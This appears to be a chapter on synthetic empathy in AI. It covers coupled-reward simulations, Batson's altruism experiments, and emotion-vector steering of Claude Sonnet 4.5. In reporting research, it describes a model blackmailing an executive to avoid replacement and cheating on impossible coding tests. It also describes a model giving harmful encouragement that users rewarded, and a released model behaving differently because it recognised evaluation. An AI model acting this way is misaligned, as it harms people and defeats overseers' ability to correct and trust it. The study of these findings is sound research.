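Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested this in simulated agents that have to keep themselves fed. (Man is one of the two neuroscientists who proposed building vulnerable machines.) Each agent has an energy level and a set point, the level it needs to stay near. Its drive measures how far it is from the set point. The reward after each step is the fall in its drive, multiplied by a constant *k*:

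reward = *k*(drive before − drive after)

Eating therefore earns a hungry agent a reward, and getting hungrier costs it one. Coupling changes only what goes into the drive:

drive = own drive + *w* × partner's drive

Yoshida and Man set *w* at 0.5, so the partner's hunger counts half as much as the agent's own. This weight serves the same purpose as the *w* that kept the cleaning robot considerate in the last request.

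In two of the three tasks, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. Suppose an agent is 0.2 below its set point, its partner is 0.6 below, and a piece of food raises either of them by 0.1. If the agent eats the food, its own drive falls by 0.03, from 0.04 to 0.01. If it gives the food away, its partner's drive falls by 0.11, from 0.36 to 0.25, and half of that fall, 0.055, counts for a coupled agent. A coupled agent therefore does better by giving, while an uncoupled agent gains nothing from it. Because of the squaring, the same food lowers the drive more when the need is larger, so with a weight of one half, the agent should give food away when its partner is at least roughly twice as far below the set point as it is.

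### Sharing food

The first task imitates an experiment in which brown capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. One simulated agent, the possessor, has the food and at each step either eats or passes food to its partner, which can only receive. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step, and only food restores it. An episode lasts up to 2,000 steps but ends early if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

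An uncoupled agent that has the food never has a reason to pass it, because its energy is sure to be high if it eats but may drop or stay low if it doesn't.

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. The first could not observe its partner's energy and was not coupled to it. The second could only observe it, which they call cognitive empathy. The third was only coupled to it, which they call affective empathy. The fourth had both. After training, the two uncoupled possessors rarely passed food and the episodes stayed short, while the two coupled ones kept both agents alive for much longer.

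The coupled possessor that couldn't observe its partner passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. The coupled possessor that could observe its partner was more likely to pass food when the partner needed it. Of the four possessors, only this one both tracks its partner's state and values it, as the definition of synthetic empathy requires.

In the second task, the agents are on a row of five positions, with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other, so the possessor now has to fetch food and carry it across. Energy falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each piece of food. The episode ends if either agent's energy moves more than 1 from its set point.

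In the third task, both agents move freely in an open field and can eat, carry food and pass it on. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and depends on the other to bring it food. While both can move, each also has a small chance of an accident that immobilises it at once. In one run with coupled agents, one agent fetched food for its immobilised partner, which recovered enough to move again. In all three tasks, only coupled agents learned to share.

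Yoshida and Man conclude that perceiving a partner's need did not by itself lead to helping. That is true of their agents, but the observing agent's reward did not depend on the partner's energy. Knowing that the partner was hungry could have changed the agent's behaviour only if the partner's survival served the agent's own needs in some other way. The one possible way was that the episode ends for both agents if the partner starves, but a well-fed agent loses almost nothing when that happens, because its reward comes only from reducing hunger. The failure of observation alone was therefore built into the first two tasks. It is not evidence that people are unmoved when they understand someone's need, since most people already have some concern for others, which that understanding can direct.

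### Reading a partner by reading oneself

In these comparisons, the simulator gave the agent the true value of its partner's energy, as it did in an earlier version of the work, Yoshida and Man's *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). A human partner cannot supply that number, so in the 2025 paper Yoshida and Man had agents infer it from something like a facial expression.

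Each agent contains a fixed network that converts its energy level into five numbers, called its expression, which anyone can see. The possessor has access to both its own energy level and its own expression, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to infer the energy from the expression. It then applies the decoder to its partner's expression and treats the result as the partner's energy. Similarly, a person who knows how tired she is when she yawns might assume that other people are just as tired when they yawn.

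With this arrangement, Yoshida and Man measured how long both agents survived in the grid task, averaging over 20 runs. They also tried decoders that they had left untrained, with random connections:

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes only | about 350 steps | about 300 to 370 |
| Coupled only | about 2,150 | about 1,630 |
| Observes and coupled | about 2,600 to 2,800 | about 1,130 to 1,180 |

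The ranges are there because an observing agent could receive either the raw expression or the decoded energy level, which made no significant difference.

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the possessors that only observed must have fed theirs very little. The average advantage of adding observation to coupling is uncertain, because the margins of error for coupling alone (about 560 steps either way) and for the best version with both (about 370) overlap.

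The survival times with untrained decoders surprised Yoshida and Man. Partners of coupled agents lived several times longer than partners of agents that only observed, even though a random network can't decode how hungry a partner is. This did not happen in the first task, and the researchers suggest that it may have to do with energy being a continuous quantity in the grid. One possible explanation is that a random decoder's output still changes whenever the partner's energy does. In some runs, feeding the partner might lower the false reading of distress, so the agent would learn to feed it, while in others feeding might raise the reading. The results varied enormously between runs, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

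If that is what happened, the agents with untrained decoders were reducing a number that was related to their partner's hunger only by chance. Even a trained decoder couples the agent to what the partner shows. The cleaning robot's partner might say she is fine because she doesn't want a fuss, and a robot coupled to her expression would leave her alone.

The method also depends on both agents expressing hunger in the same way. Yoshida and Man gave them identical expression networks, reasonably assuming that members of one species show their feelings alike. A robot that flashes a light when its battery is low can learn from its own case what a flashing light means, but it would have to learn what a sigh means from its partner's behaviour or from being told.

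### An agent simple enough to take apart

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026), a preprint by an independent research engineer, repeats the comparison with a much simpler agent that does not learn. The agent predicts how each available course of action would affect its own internal state and chooses the one with the best predicted result. Coupling adds the partner's distress, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's own distress in that prediction.

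In the simplest task, the agent has one piece of food and can eat it, pass it or do nothing. Its energy is 0.55 and its partner's is 0.20. Sanyal calculated that the agent switches from eating to passing when the weight reaches about 0.91. An uncoupled agent eats the food and ends with 0.79, while its partner has 0.19. An agent with a weight of 0.95 passes the food and ends with 0.54, while its partner has 0.44. Compared with eating, passing leaves the agent with 0.25 less energy and its partner with 0.25 more.

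The switch requires a much higher weight than the 0.5 that was enough for Yoshida and Man. One likely reason is that distress in Sanyal's agent rises in proportion to the shortfall, not with its square, so a nearly starving partner gets no extra consideration. The same weight can make one agent generous and another selfish, so a partner can't learn much from the weight without knowing how the agent measures distress.

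Sanyal's other task is a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard between them. An uncoupled agent fetches the food, eats it and idles while its partner's energy runs down to 0.02. A coupled agent carries the food to its partner and hands it over at the ninth step. The partner ends with 0.27, and the agent ends with 0.605, compared with 0.745 for the uncoupled agent. Letting an uncoupled agent see its partner's energy changed nothing in either task. Unlike Yoshida and Man, Sanyal let the episode continue if the partner died, so the coupled agent could not have been helping merely to keep the episode going.

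Because the agent was simple, Sanyal could disable one part at a time, as neuroscientists do when they study brain damage. Switching off the coupling stopped the agent from helping in both tasks. Feeding the coupling a wrong value for the partner's energy also stopped the helping, so the agent had not become generous simply because it was more distressed. A sham lesion, which left the coupling intact, did not affect helping.

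Sanyal also varied how much energy the agents used and how much they gained from food. Under the lightest load, the agent in the corridor helped at every weight tested from 0.25 upwards. Under the medium and heavy loads, it did not rescue its partner at any weight up to 1. Its distress at its partner's condition did not give it more time or food. Similarly, a daughter in failing health may no longer be able to lift her father off the floor, and leaving him there would not show that she didn't care.

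The preprint claims no finding about empathy or altruism. It concludes only that access to the partner's state has no effect "in this controller", because with a weight of zero there is no path from the partner to the agent's choices. This is a fair account of its results. The simulations are useful mainly for showing how a weight on the partner's distress can affect those choices, and how its effects depend on perception and circumstances.

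### What the partner could give back

In both studies, the researchers built in the link between the partner's state and the agent's own. Yoshida and Man's agents learned how to act on that link and Sanyal's worked it out, but nothing that happened to any of the agents determined how much weight they gave the partner's hunger. The proposal that an agent could come to value a partner through depending on her help requires that weight to come from the agent's experience.

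Neither the food-sharing task nor the grid task could test that proposal, because the partner has no way to help the possessor in return, even if the possessor feeds it for 2,000 steps. This makes the helping more impressive in one respect, since the possessor cannot have been helping in order to get help later. It also means that the possessor had no chance to learn what makes a partner willing to help.

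The open field comes closer, because either agent may end up immobile and need the other. An uncoupled agent could have had a selfish reason to rescue its partner, since the partner might later rescue it, but this reason was weak. While both agents are mobile, each has an accident with probability 0.0005 per step, or about once in 2,000 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, and averaging over when the accident might happen, a possible future rescue counts for only about a twentieth of one the agent needs now.

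The uncoupled agents had this incentive and still did not learn to help, so the incentive alone can't explain why the coupled agents did. The agents also didn't have to earn each other's help. Yoshida and Man trained both with a single shared network, so when one became more helpful, the other did too. Neither had to discover that its partner helped less after being neglected.

A more direct test would start with *w* at zero, make accidents common, and pair each agent with a partner that remembered who had brought it food and refused to help those who hadn't. An uncoupled agent would probably learn to bring food. The experimenters could then replace the partner with one that could never move, and measure how long the agent kept bringing food. According to the argument from extinction, the agent should stop once it had learned that this partner couldn't help it.

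### Helping in order to feel better

A coupled agent is rewarded only when its own drive falls, so a sceptic could say that it helps only for its own relief. According to *Why help others?*, a review of research on rodents and young children, Darwin similarly thought that people relieve another's suffering to relieve their own painful feelings at the same time. The review also mentions the opposing view, that someone distressed by another's suffering is more inclined to get away from it than to help.

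Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, set out how one might distinguish altruism from egoism in people. They define altruism as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase another's welfare, and egoism as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase one's own. An ultimate goal is something the person values for its own sake. They point out that feeling better after helping does not make the motive egoistic. People are usually pleased when they get what they want, but the pleasure may be a result of reaching the goal rather than the goal itself.

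One act of help can serve both goals, so observers have to find a situation in which the two would lead to different actions, much as the firm's move showed why Anna had kept her old car.

Batson and his colleagues began to apply this reasoning to empathy in 1981. In the "Elaine experiment", as *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* calls it, women watched on a monitor as a young woman named Elaine received uncomfortable electric shocks. The participants didn't know that Elaine was fictional. She reacted especially badly to the shocks, and the experimenters asked each participant whether she would take the remaining ones in Elaine's place. To vary how much empathy the participants felt, the experimenters told some that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, and others that Elaine's were very different. They also told some participants that if they declined they could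 leave, and others that if they declined they would have to stay and watch.

Participants who wanted only to stop feeling upset should help less often when they could leave. Those who wanted Elaine's suffering to end should be about as likely to help either way.

Participants helped less when leaving was easy only if Elaine seemed different from them. By 1991, Batson and Shaw could report the same pattern in more than half a dozen experiments of this design. Helping was relatively low among people who felt little empathy and could leave easily, and high in the other three groups. Easy escape also reduced helping among people who felt mostly anxious and upset rather than sympathetic and tender, so some people do seem to help to relieve their own distress.

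### Other selfish explanations

The escape experiments rule out only one kind of self-interest. People who feel sympathy may also help to avoid guilt, which they can't escape by leaving the room, or to avoid other people's disapproval. Fultz and colleagues tested the role of disapproval by giving women a chance to help a lonely student without anyone finding out if they refused. Those who felt more empathy still helped more.

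Guilt is harder to remove, but a good excuse can reduce it. In one experiment, participants learned either that five of seven people asked before them had agreed to help a young woman, or that only two had. Participants who felt little empathy helped less when most others had refused, while those who felt a lot helped at a high rate in both cases.

In a second experiment, participants could volunteer to take shocks for someone else, but only if they passed a test first. Some were told that most students passed, and others that most failed. A person who only wanted a clear conscience could volunteer for the difficult test and then not try very hard, and nobody could tell that the failure was an excuse. When they believed the test was difficult, participants with little empathy did worse, while those with a lot of empathy did better, presumably because they were trying harder to pass.

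Batson and colleagues led participants to expect that they could save someone from electric shocks, then told some of them that the shocks had been cancelled by chance. Participants who felt a lot of empathy were as pleased by this as by preventing the shocks themselves. If they had wanted to help for the satisfaction of having helped, the cancellation should have disappointed them.

People may also help because they want to share the other person's relief, which Batson and Shaw call empathic joy. To test this, experimenters told participants that the chance of a needy person's situation having improved by a second interview was 20%, 50% or 80%, and let them choose between hearing that interview and hearing one with somebody else. People seeking empathic joy should choose the second interview more often as the chance of improvement rises. Participants with more empathy chose it more often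 than the others, but their interest did not increase with the chance of improvement.

It is less settled whether people help because empathy makes them sad and they want to cheer themselves up. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues reported evidence for this theory, while Batson's group and others reported evidence against it. Batson and Shaw think it is probably wrong, but add that "we may be the ones who are wrong".

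A later objection to the escape experiments is that participants who leave may expect to keep thinking about Elaine, so leaving would not really be an escape. *Premature Release of the Prime* reports that Eric Stocks ran two experiments that varied whether people could escape psychologically, and that the results of both supported altruism, rather than the wish to be rid of the feeling, as the explanation.

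These experiments are good evidence that people who feel for someone are not helping merely to end their own discomfort. The wider claim, that no hidden self-interest explains their help, depends on having considered every possible selfish motive, and Batson and Shaw accept it only until someone proposes a better explanation. Inducing empathy also does not always make people more generous. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* used a common perspective-taking exercise before a game in which one person decides how to divide real money with another. The game measures how much people give, and the recipient need not be in any trouble, so it bears more on how reliably empathy leads to giving than on what people want when they help.

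### If the agent could look away

Yoshida and Man's agents had no action that would stop the partner's hunger from counting toward their own drive, so they could reduce that part of the drive only by feeding the partner. The same is true of Sanyal's agent. All of these agents were in the position of a participant who has to stay and watch Elaine, so their helping is compatible with either motive.

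Suppose the agent in the grid task could also turn its back on its partner, and that the partner's hunger counted only while the agent could see it. With the partner 0.6 below its set point, the coupling adds 0.18 to the agent's drive. Giving the partner a piece of food would lower the agent's drive by 0.055 and require a walk across the grid, while turning away would lower it by 0.18 immediately. The agent would also never have a reason to turn back, because the partner's drive cannot fall below zero, so looking could at best leave the agent's own drive unchanged. By contrast, people with a lot of empathy chose the second interview even when the news was likely to be bad.

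Such an agent would be like the robot that treats its partner's crying as a malfunction and switches off its microphone. A higher weight on the partner's state would make this worse, because the agent would have a stronger incentive to block out the partner's distress.

A designer could instead make the agent's distress depend on its best estimate of the partner's state, whether or not the agent is looking. The estimate would account for the 0.003 that an unfed partner loses at each step, so it would keep worsening after the agent turned away. Turning away would then bring no relief and would make it harder to help at the right time. This agent would pass the test that Batson set for Elaine's observers.

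The agent might still fail Stocks's test. If it could erase its memory of the partner, or persuade itself that somebody else had brought food, its distress would fall while the partner starved. Sanyal's agent would probably do this if it could, because it chooses whatever leads to the best prediction of its own internal state, and switching off the coupling would improve that prediction. It would in effect perform Sanyal's lesion on itself and then eat the food. Sanyal stresses that the agent's objective contains no separate term for the partner's welfare, which is supposed to make the helping more interesting. But a term that referred to the partner's actual welfare would have given the agent a reason to leave the coupling on.

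The agent should instead judge each plan by what it now expects to happen to its partner, not by how much distress it expects to register afterwards. Erasing its memory is then a bad plan, because the agent can foresee that its partner would go hungry. An agent that chose this way would be helping for the partner's sake in Batson and Shaw's sense, even though its own drive also fell whenever the partner ate. An agent of either design can be coupled, so coupling alone does not show whether it cares about its partner or only about its own relief.

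One advantage of coupling is that the agent has no reason to mind if someone else helps its partner first. In Yoshida and Man's equation, the drive falls by the same amount whoever feeds the partner. A robot rewarded for each of its own kind acts would miss a reward when someone else helped, and might even prefer its partner to keep needing it.

Someone living with a real robot would find it hard to tell these designs apart. In a one-room flat, a robot designed only to relieve its own distress at her crying might comfort her every time, because it could not get out of earshot. She would learn more if it were free to go into another room, because she could see whether it left or stayed to comfort her.

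## How synthetic empathy differs from simulated sympathy in dialogue systems

Someone who only exchanges text with a program has to judge it by its words, because she cannot see whether it stays in the room when she cries. Programmers could make machines produce sympathetic words long before anyone tried to make a machine value its partner.

### From stock sentences to language models

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by following rules. Its best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's statements into questions. In Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, a woman types that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time, and ELIZA replies, "I am sorry to hear you are depressed."

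ELIZA produced its condolence by changing "I'm" to "you are", searching for "you are" with sad, unhappy, depressed or sick anywhere after it, and copying the word it found into a stock sentence. It had four such sentences and used them in turn, so the condolence came first only because it was first on the list. When the woman confirmed that she was unhappy, ELIZA used the next sentence and asked whether she thought coming there would help her not to be unhappy. If she had first typed that she was much less depressed than last year, the rule would still have produced the condolence.

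By 2008 researchers were using examples to teach programs which kind of sympathy to offer. *Modeling Parallel and Reactive Empathy in Virtual Agents*, by McQuiggan, Robison and colleagues, describes a system called CARE, which they tested in a game about a disease outbreak on an island. When the player approaches a character, it asks how she feels, and she picks one of ten emotions. If she picks frustration, one kind of character answers with the same emotion: "I feel frustrated by this as well." Another kind tries to change her mood: "I really feel that you can get it!" She then chooses one of four responses, from "That does not help me at all" to "Thanks, I feel a lot better!"

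The researchers recorded 35 students' actions, reported emotions, heart rate and skin conductance as they played. From the replies that players had rated well, CARE learned to predict whether a moment called for sharing the player's emotion or encouraging her. Always predicting encouragement would have been right for 52% of the top-rated replies. The best model was right for 75% using only the situation in the game, and for 98% when it also used the player's emotions, bodily signals and personal characteristics. Accuracy would probably be lower than 98% for new players, because the researchers tested the models on other moments from the same 35 people, and a model could have learned to recognize individual players.

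Players gave low ratings to about half of the replies. McQuiggan and colleagues suggest that some frustrated players would have been better off with a hint, but CARE didn't control hints and only chose between two tones of voice.

A language model composes its reply to someone in trouble from what it learned in training on human writing and, usually, on people's ratings, rather than picking from stock sentences or choosing between two tones. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from someone whose boss had fired them that day, without warning, after fifteen years. The model's reply began with a sentence nobody had written for it in advance, "That's a rough situation, especially after 15 years," and went on to offer a few thoughts. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) cites evidence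 that models trained on people's ratings produce positive emotion reliably but handle negative emotion less well.

### A template for sympathy

Language models are more formulaic than their fluency suggests. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to people who had asked for support on Reddit and marked the phrases in each reply that used each of ten tactics: expressing an emotion, encouraging the other person, validating a feeling, giving information, paraphrasing the problem, suggesting another way of looking at it, disclosing a similar experience, giving advice, offering assistance and asking a question.

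The models' replies mostly followed one template. A reply may open with an expression of emotion, then paraphrases the problem and validates the feeling. After that, it alternates between practical passages (advice, information, more paraphrase) and supportive ones (validation, encouragement, another perspective). For example, one reply to a person whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm starts with "I'm really sorry to hear that", restates the problem, calls it understandable to feel passionate about something enjoyable, lists six strategies from time limits to professional help, and closes by saying it's okay to take a step back.

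In the first sample, the template fitted between 83% and 90% of the replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and 40% of those by human writers with a background in psychology. Gueorguieva and colleagues had built the template partly by searching this sample for patterns that fitted the models, which biased the comparison towards a higher fit for the models. They then tested the same template on three newer models' replies to 1,000 further posts. It fitted 60% to 83% of these replies and 6% of the popular Reddit comments on the same posts. In both samples, when the template fitted a model's reply, it covered 81% to 92% of the text.

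Some of that gap arises because 68% of the human commenters in the second sample told a similar story of their own, and the template has no place for such stories. The models in the first sample never told one, which is appropriate because it would have been invented. The template also has no place for questions or offers of help.

Raters preferred the models' replies to the human ones, and a formulaic reply can still be sincere. Many people who say the stock phrase "I'm sorry for your loss" at a funeral mean it. But the template makes the wording weaker evidence of care, because a model that has learned it can produce a caring reply to almost any post, whatever else is happening inside the model.

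### Sympathy for everyone

Another way to test what produces a program's sympathy is to keep the problem the same and change the person who reports it. In *The Illusion of Empathy?*, Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which was designed to avoid controversial subjects. When told "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied that it hated that this was happening and asked what had happened. When told "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Both messages reported bullying, so the bullying can't have determined which reply Zo gave.

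Cuadra and colleagues prompted language models of the time to show empathy while talking with or about people of 65 identities. The models sometimes refused to answer a person who mentioned being neurodivergent. They showed as much empathy to people with harmful ideologies, such as homophobia, as to the people those ideologies harm, and could be encouraging about Nazism.

Showing everyone the same sympathy is not obviously a fault. A nurse who looks after every patient would look after a Nazi too, but she can be sorry that he is in pain without encouraging his politics. A program that responds warmly to whatever people tell it about themselves doesn't distinguish between their pain and their opinions.

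The same study scored the models' replies by computer and found that they did worse than people at interpreting and exploring the user's experience. Later models seem to have improved at interpreting. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' two samples, at least 95% of each model's replies paraphrased the problem. Exploring remained rare, and models in the first sample asked a question in only 1% to 11% of their replies. However, each model wrote only one reply to each post, so it would never have seen an answer. We can't tell from these figures whether newer models still treat people differently based on identity, because Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the writers of the replies, not the people they were writing to.

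Cuadra and colleagues write that such programs "display" empathy rather than "express" it, because they take expressing something to mean letting it out, and they think a program has nothing inside that needs to get out. That wording is reasonable for ELIZA. Whether it suits a language model depends on what happens inside the model, which they did not examine.

### What the words come from, and what else it governs

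An agent has synthetic empathy when its partner's state changes what it values, and that change affects both what it says and what it does. In simulated sympathy, the sympathetic words have some other cause, and the agent gives no weight to the partner's good when it chooses what to do.

Suppose two cleaning robots both say "That sounds like a hard day" when their partners come home miserable. One has a table that matches complaints with kind remarks. The other values an evening less when its partner is miserable, so it makes the remark and also leaves the floor around her chair until tomorrow. A listener couldn't tell them apart. But deleting the first robot's table would stop the remark and leave its cleaning unchanged, while deleting the value the second robot gives to its partner's ease would stop the remark and also lead it to vacuum around her chair that evening.

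Even if the second robot had said nothing, it would still have had synthetic empathy, because it would still have left the floor alone for her sake.

In ELIZA, the word "depressed" determined only one sentence, and in CARE, the player's situation determined only the tone of a sentence or two. A user's situation can determine more than this even in a program that only talks, because some words are also acts. When a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about weeks of sharp chest pains that he was sure were nothing to worry about, the model thanked him for telling it and said it had to be direct about getting proper attention. A program that only produced comforting words could more easily have reassured him. The model trained by RLVER on a simulated user's mood is an intermediate case, because the user's state determined its reward but it could only talk.

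A current language model, trained with reinforcement learning and given tasks and tools, is harder to classify than any of these. The same network writes condolences, sends emails and edits code. It has no separate table of kind remarks that an engineer could delete, so researchers must examine the network's internals or run experiments to find out what else the cause of its kind words affects.

### Emotion vectors in a language model

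Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic has since superseded, write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the network's internal activity while it processed those stories, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with an emotion such as desperation. They could then measure how strongly the pattern was present at any moment, or add it to the network's activity to see how the model's behavior changed, which is called steering.

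The vectors respond to what a message means as well as to its wording. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking some Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Just before the model replied, the "terrified" vector was much stronger when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The user was equally cheerful in both versions, so the model was responding to the danger to the user rather than copying the user's mood, which is a form of perspective-taking.

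The "loving" vector is the most obvious candidate for something like concern. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the one that would suit a reply, and this vector's activation rose before the model answered every one. It rose for a person who had been fired after fifteen years and for someone who had found out that honey never spoils. They take this to mean that the model prepares a caring response whatever the user expresses. The rise is therefore poor evidence of concern for the person who was fired, since it also occurs when the user has no trouble to be concerned about.

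### Do the vectors influence choices?

In one experiment, the model was asked which of two activities it would prefer. Adding the "blissful" vector while it read about an activity made it choose that activity more often, and adding the "hostile" vector made it choose that activity less often. The vectors may have changed only what the model says about itself, but other experiments gave it tasks to carry out.

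In one experiment, the model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. Alex learns that it is about to be replaced, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. Steering with a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this rate to 72%, and the same amount of the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated in about 5% of attempts when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector, and in about 70% when they strongly increased it.

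*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors also changes the behaviour of much smaller models, down to one with 124 million parameters. Expressed empathy is harder to isolate. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) steered models towards particular aspects of empathy and found that strengthening one aspect shifted the others. A developer who steered a model to explore a user's feelings more might also change other aspects of the empathy it expresses.

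### Do they amount to concern?

An emotion can drive an agent's actions without being about anyone else's good. Alex's desperation, for example, led the model to threaten Kyle to save Alex. To show that a model is concerned for its partner, an experiment would have to find that the model acts because something is good or bad for the partner.

The closest result is evidence against the "loving" vector representing a wish for the user's good. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from someone who believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was now scared to paint. By default, the model politely explained why coincidences feel meaningful and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings a gift and suggested painting the sunrise after storms. With the vector subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly than it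 had by default. Adding the vector therefore made the response warmer but less helpful. If the vector represented such a wish, adding it should have made the model try harder to free this person from a frightening delusion.

Too much tenderness also leads parents to indulge their children, and the researchers were adding an unnatural amount. These are fair reasons not to draw a firm conclusion from one example. But an indulgent parent would at least want to know whether the child was being harmed, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the vector made the model more attentive to signs of harm to the user.

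In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) give a more general reason for doubt. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. Goldenberg and Gross see no such reorganization in Claude, whose network performs the same fixed computation at every step, and conclude that it has learned to represent emotional concepts without having functional emotions. They don't think a machine would need a body or conscious feelings to have them, and they would accept evidence that its emotion-like states changed its processing over a sustained period.

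Goldenberg and Gross's argument is stronger for attention and speed than for motivation. A jump in blackmail from 22% to 72% looks very like a change in motivation, as far as behaviour can show one. But even if they are wrong and Claude does have functional emotions, those emotions may not include concern, because greed and spite are functional emotions too.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant and did not find one. The vectors mostly track whatever emotion matters to the next few words. Because care lasts, this might seem to rule it out. *Functional Emotion Without Character* lists three things that current models would need for an emotional character: continuity over time, a body-like system that gives them something at stake, and a model of themselves that ties their history to lasting values.

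The missing state is weak evidence, though, because what lasts in the woman who moved home for her father is a disposition to respond if he calls. A model could have a disposition like that without any lasting activity, and within a conversation it can look back at what the user told it earlier. After the conversation ends, it would need some record of this particular user. Without one, it could at most be like the nurse who has forgotten her patient by the next week.

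These experiments show that emotion vectors influence a language model's choices, but they leave open whether the model has any concern for the user. A more direct experiment would change how distressed the model thinks the user is, without changing the model's own operative emotion, and test whether the model then gives up something in its task to help.

### Four tests

Behavioural experiments can help when an agent's internal workings are hard to interpret. Four such experiments give evidence about whether an agent values its partner, and each changes something that matters to some agents but not to others.

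The first test is to end the partner's usefulness, as when the cleaning robot's partner breaks both wrists, and wait long enough for the agent to learn that she can't help. The second is to give the agent a false signal of her state, for example by making her look at ease when she is miserable. In the third, the agent has to give up something it values to help her. In the fourth, the agent gets more help from her by saying something hurtful, such as a reproach, than by saying something kind.

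The table gives the predictions for four agents. The imitating model has learned to talk the way kind people do, and nothing else it does depends on its partner's state. The coupled agent's distress depends on the signal it receives from its partner, as in most of the food-sharing simulations, and not on its best estimate of how the partner is really doing.

| Test | Imitating dialogue model | Help-only learner | Agent that has acquired final value for the partner | Coupled agent |
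|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can no longer help | Same kind words as before | Stops looking after her once it has learned this | Goes on looking after her, perhaps less than before | Goes on looking after her |
| A false signal shows her at ease | Words suit the signal; actions stay the same | Treats her as at ease until its requests start to fail | Treats her as at ease, but checks if it has reason to doubt the signal | Treats her as at ease and has no reason to check |
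| Helping her is costly | Kind words but no sacrifice | Pays only as much as her future help is worth | Pays up to a limit set by how much it values her good | Pays up to a limit set by the weight, unless it can block the signal more cheaply |
| Harmful words win more help | Seldom uses them, because kind people seldom do | Uses them whenever they pay | Avoids them unless the gain outweighs the harm to her | Avoids those that make her look distressed |

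No single row of the table separates all four agents. The imitating model does well when the partner can no longer help it, because its kind words never depended on her help, so the experimenter has to watch what an agent does as well as what it says. The last two agents differ mainly in how they respond to the false signal, but also in whether they have a reason to say something pleasing but harmful. If the partner has chest pains and wants to hear that they are nothing, a robot coupled to her expression has a reason to tell her so, while a robot that values her health has a reason not to.

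Combining tests also helps. In the earlier example of the partner who broke her wrists, one robot was rewarded only for a clean room and another also valued her ease directly. While she could still open doors, both would give up 0.3 in reward to cheer her up, so the experimenter couldn't tell them apart. After the accident, her ease is worth 0 to the first robot and 0.2 to the second, so a test that required them to give up as little as 0.1 would distinguish them.

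An imitating model with tools is hard to place in the table, because it can imitate kind people's actions as well as their words. It might put its task aside for a partner in trouble because people in stories do. If it did this reliably, and gave something up to do it, for a partner who could give nothing back, it would meet the four conditions for synthetic empathy, which don't depend on where a disposition came from. But the imitation might be unreliable. A model might make the sacrifice only when the situation resembled a familiar story, so the experimenter should include some situations that nobody has written stories about.

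### Tests that researchers have run

The simulations of coupled agents come close to the first test, since the coupled agents in the food-sharing task fed a partner that could never help them in return. Sanyal ran a version of the second test while disabling a coupled agent part by part. The agent stopped helping when it received a wrong value for its partner's energy. Neither result is evidence for or against acquired value.

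*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) applies the third test to three small language models. In the scenarios, completing a task conflicts with helping a person in trouble. In one, the model is collecting coins when it comes across somebody being harassed. Cadile had two larger models write responses to such scenarios, with instructions to put human wellbeing first in some and efficiency first in others. Cadile then compared the activity that the two sets of responses produced in a small model, and used the difference as a direction for steering it.

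Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, noted the harassment and continued its mission when steered towards efficiency, but stepped in to support the victim when steered the other way. Across all scenarios and steering strengths, it changed as intended 65% of the time, compared with 62% for a second model. The third, which had no safety training, became more helpful in 94% of attempts but produced empty or repetitive output when Cadile steered it towards efficiency.

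The direction may have little to do with the victim. Cadile suspects that it measures "absence of task focus" more than the presence of empathy, which is plausible because the instructions that produced it contrasted people with efficiency. A model that stopped collecting coins to look at the scenery might also score well. The sacrifice was also fictional, since the model had no coins and no reward that depended on them. A model that only imitates empathy could pass this version of the test by writing that it would stop collecting coins.

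The fourth test has produced the clearest results for language models, and they are disappointing. When Williams and colleagues let a small minority of simulated users reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them, as a help-only learner would. The blackmail scenario is a similar test, because a threat to Kyle may get Alex something that a polite email won't. The unsteered model threatened Kyle in about one run in five. However, nobody had trained it to value Alex's survival, and it may have been writing what an AI in a thriller would do.

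### When the model recognises the test

Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail experiments. They explain that the released version never blackmailed Kyle in this scenario because it was too aware of being evaluated. We can therefore infer very little from that result about what it would do to a real person in Kyle's position.

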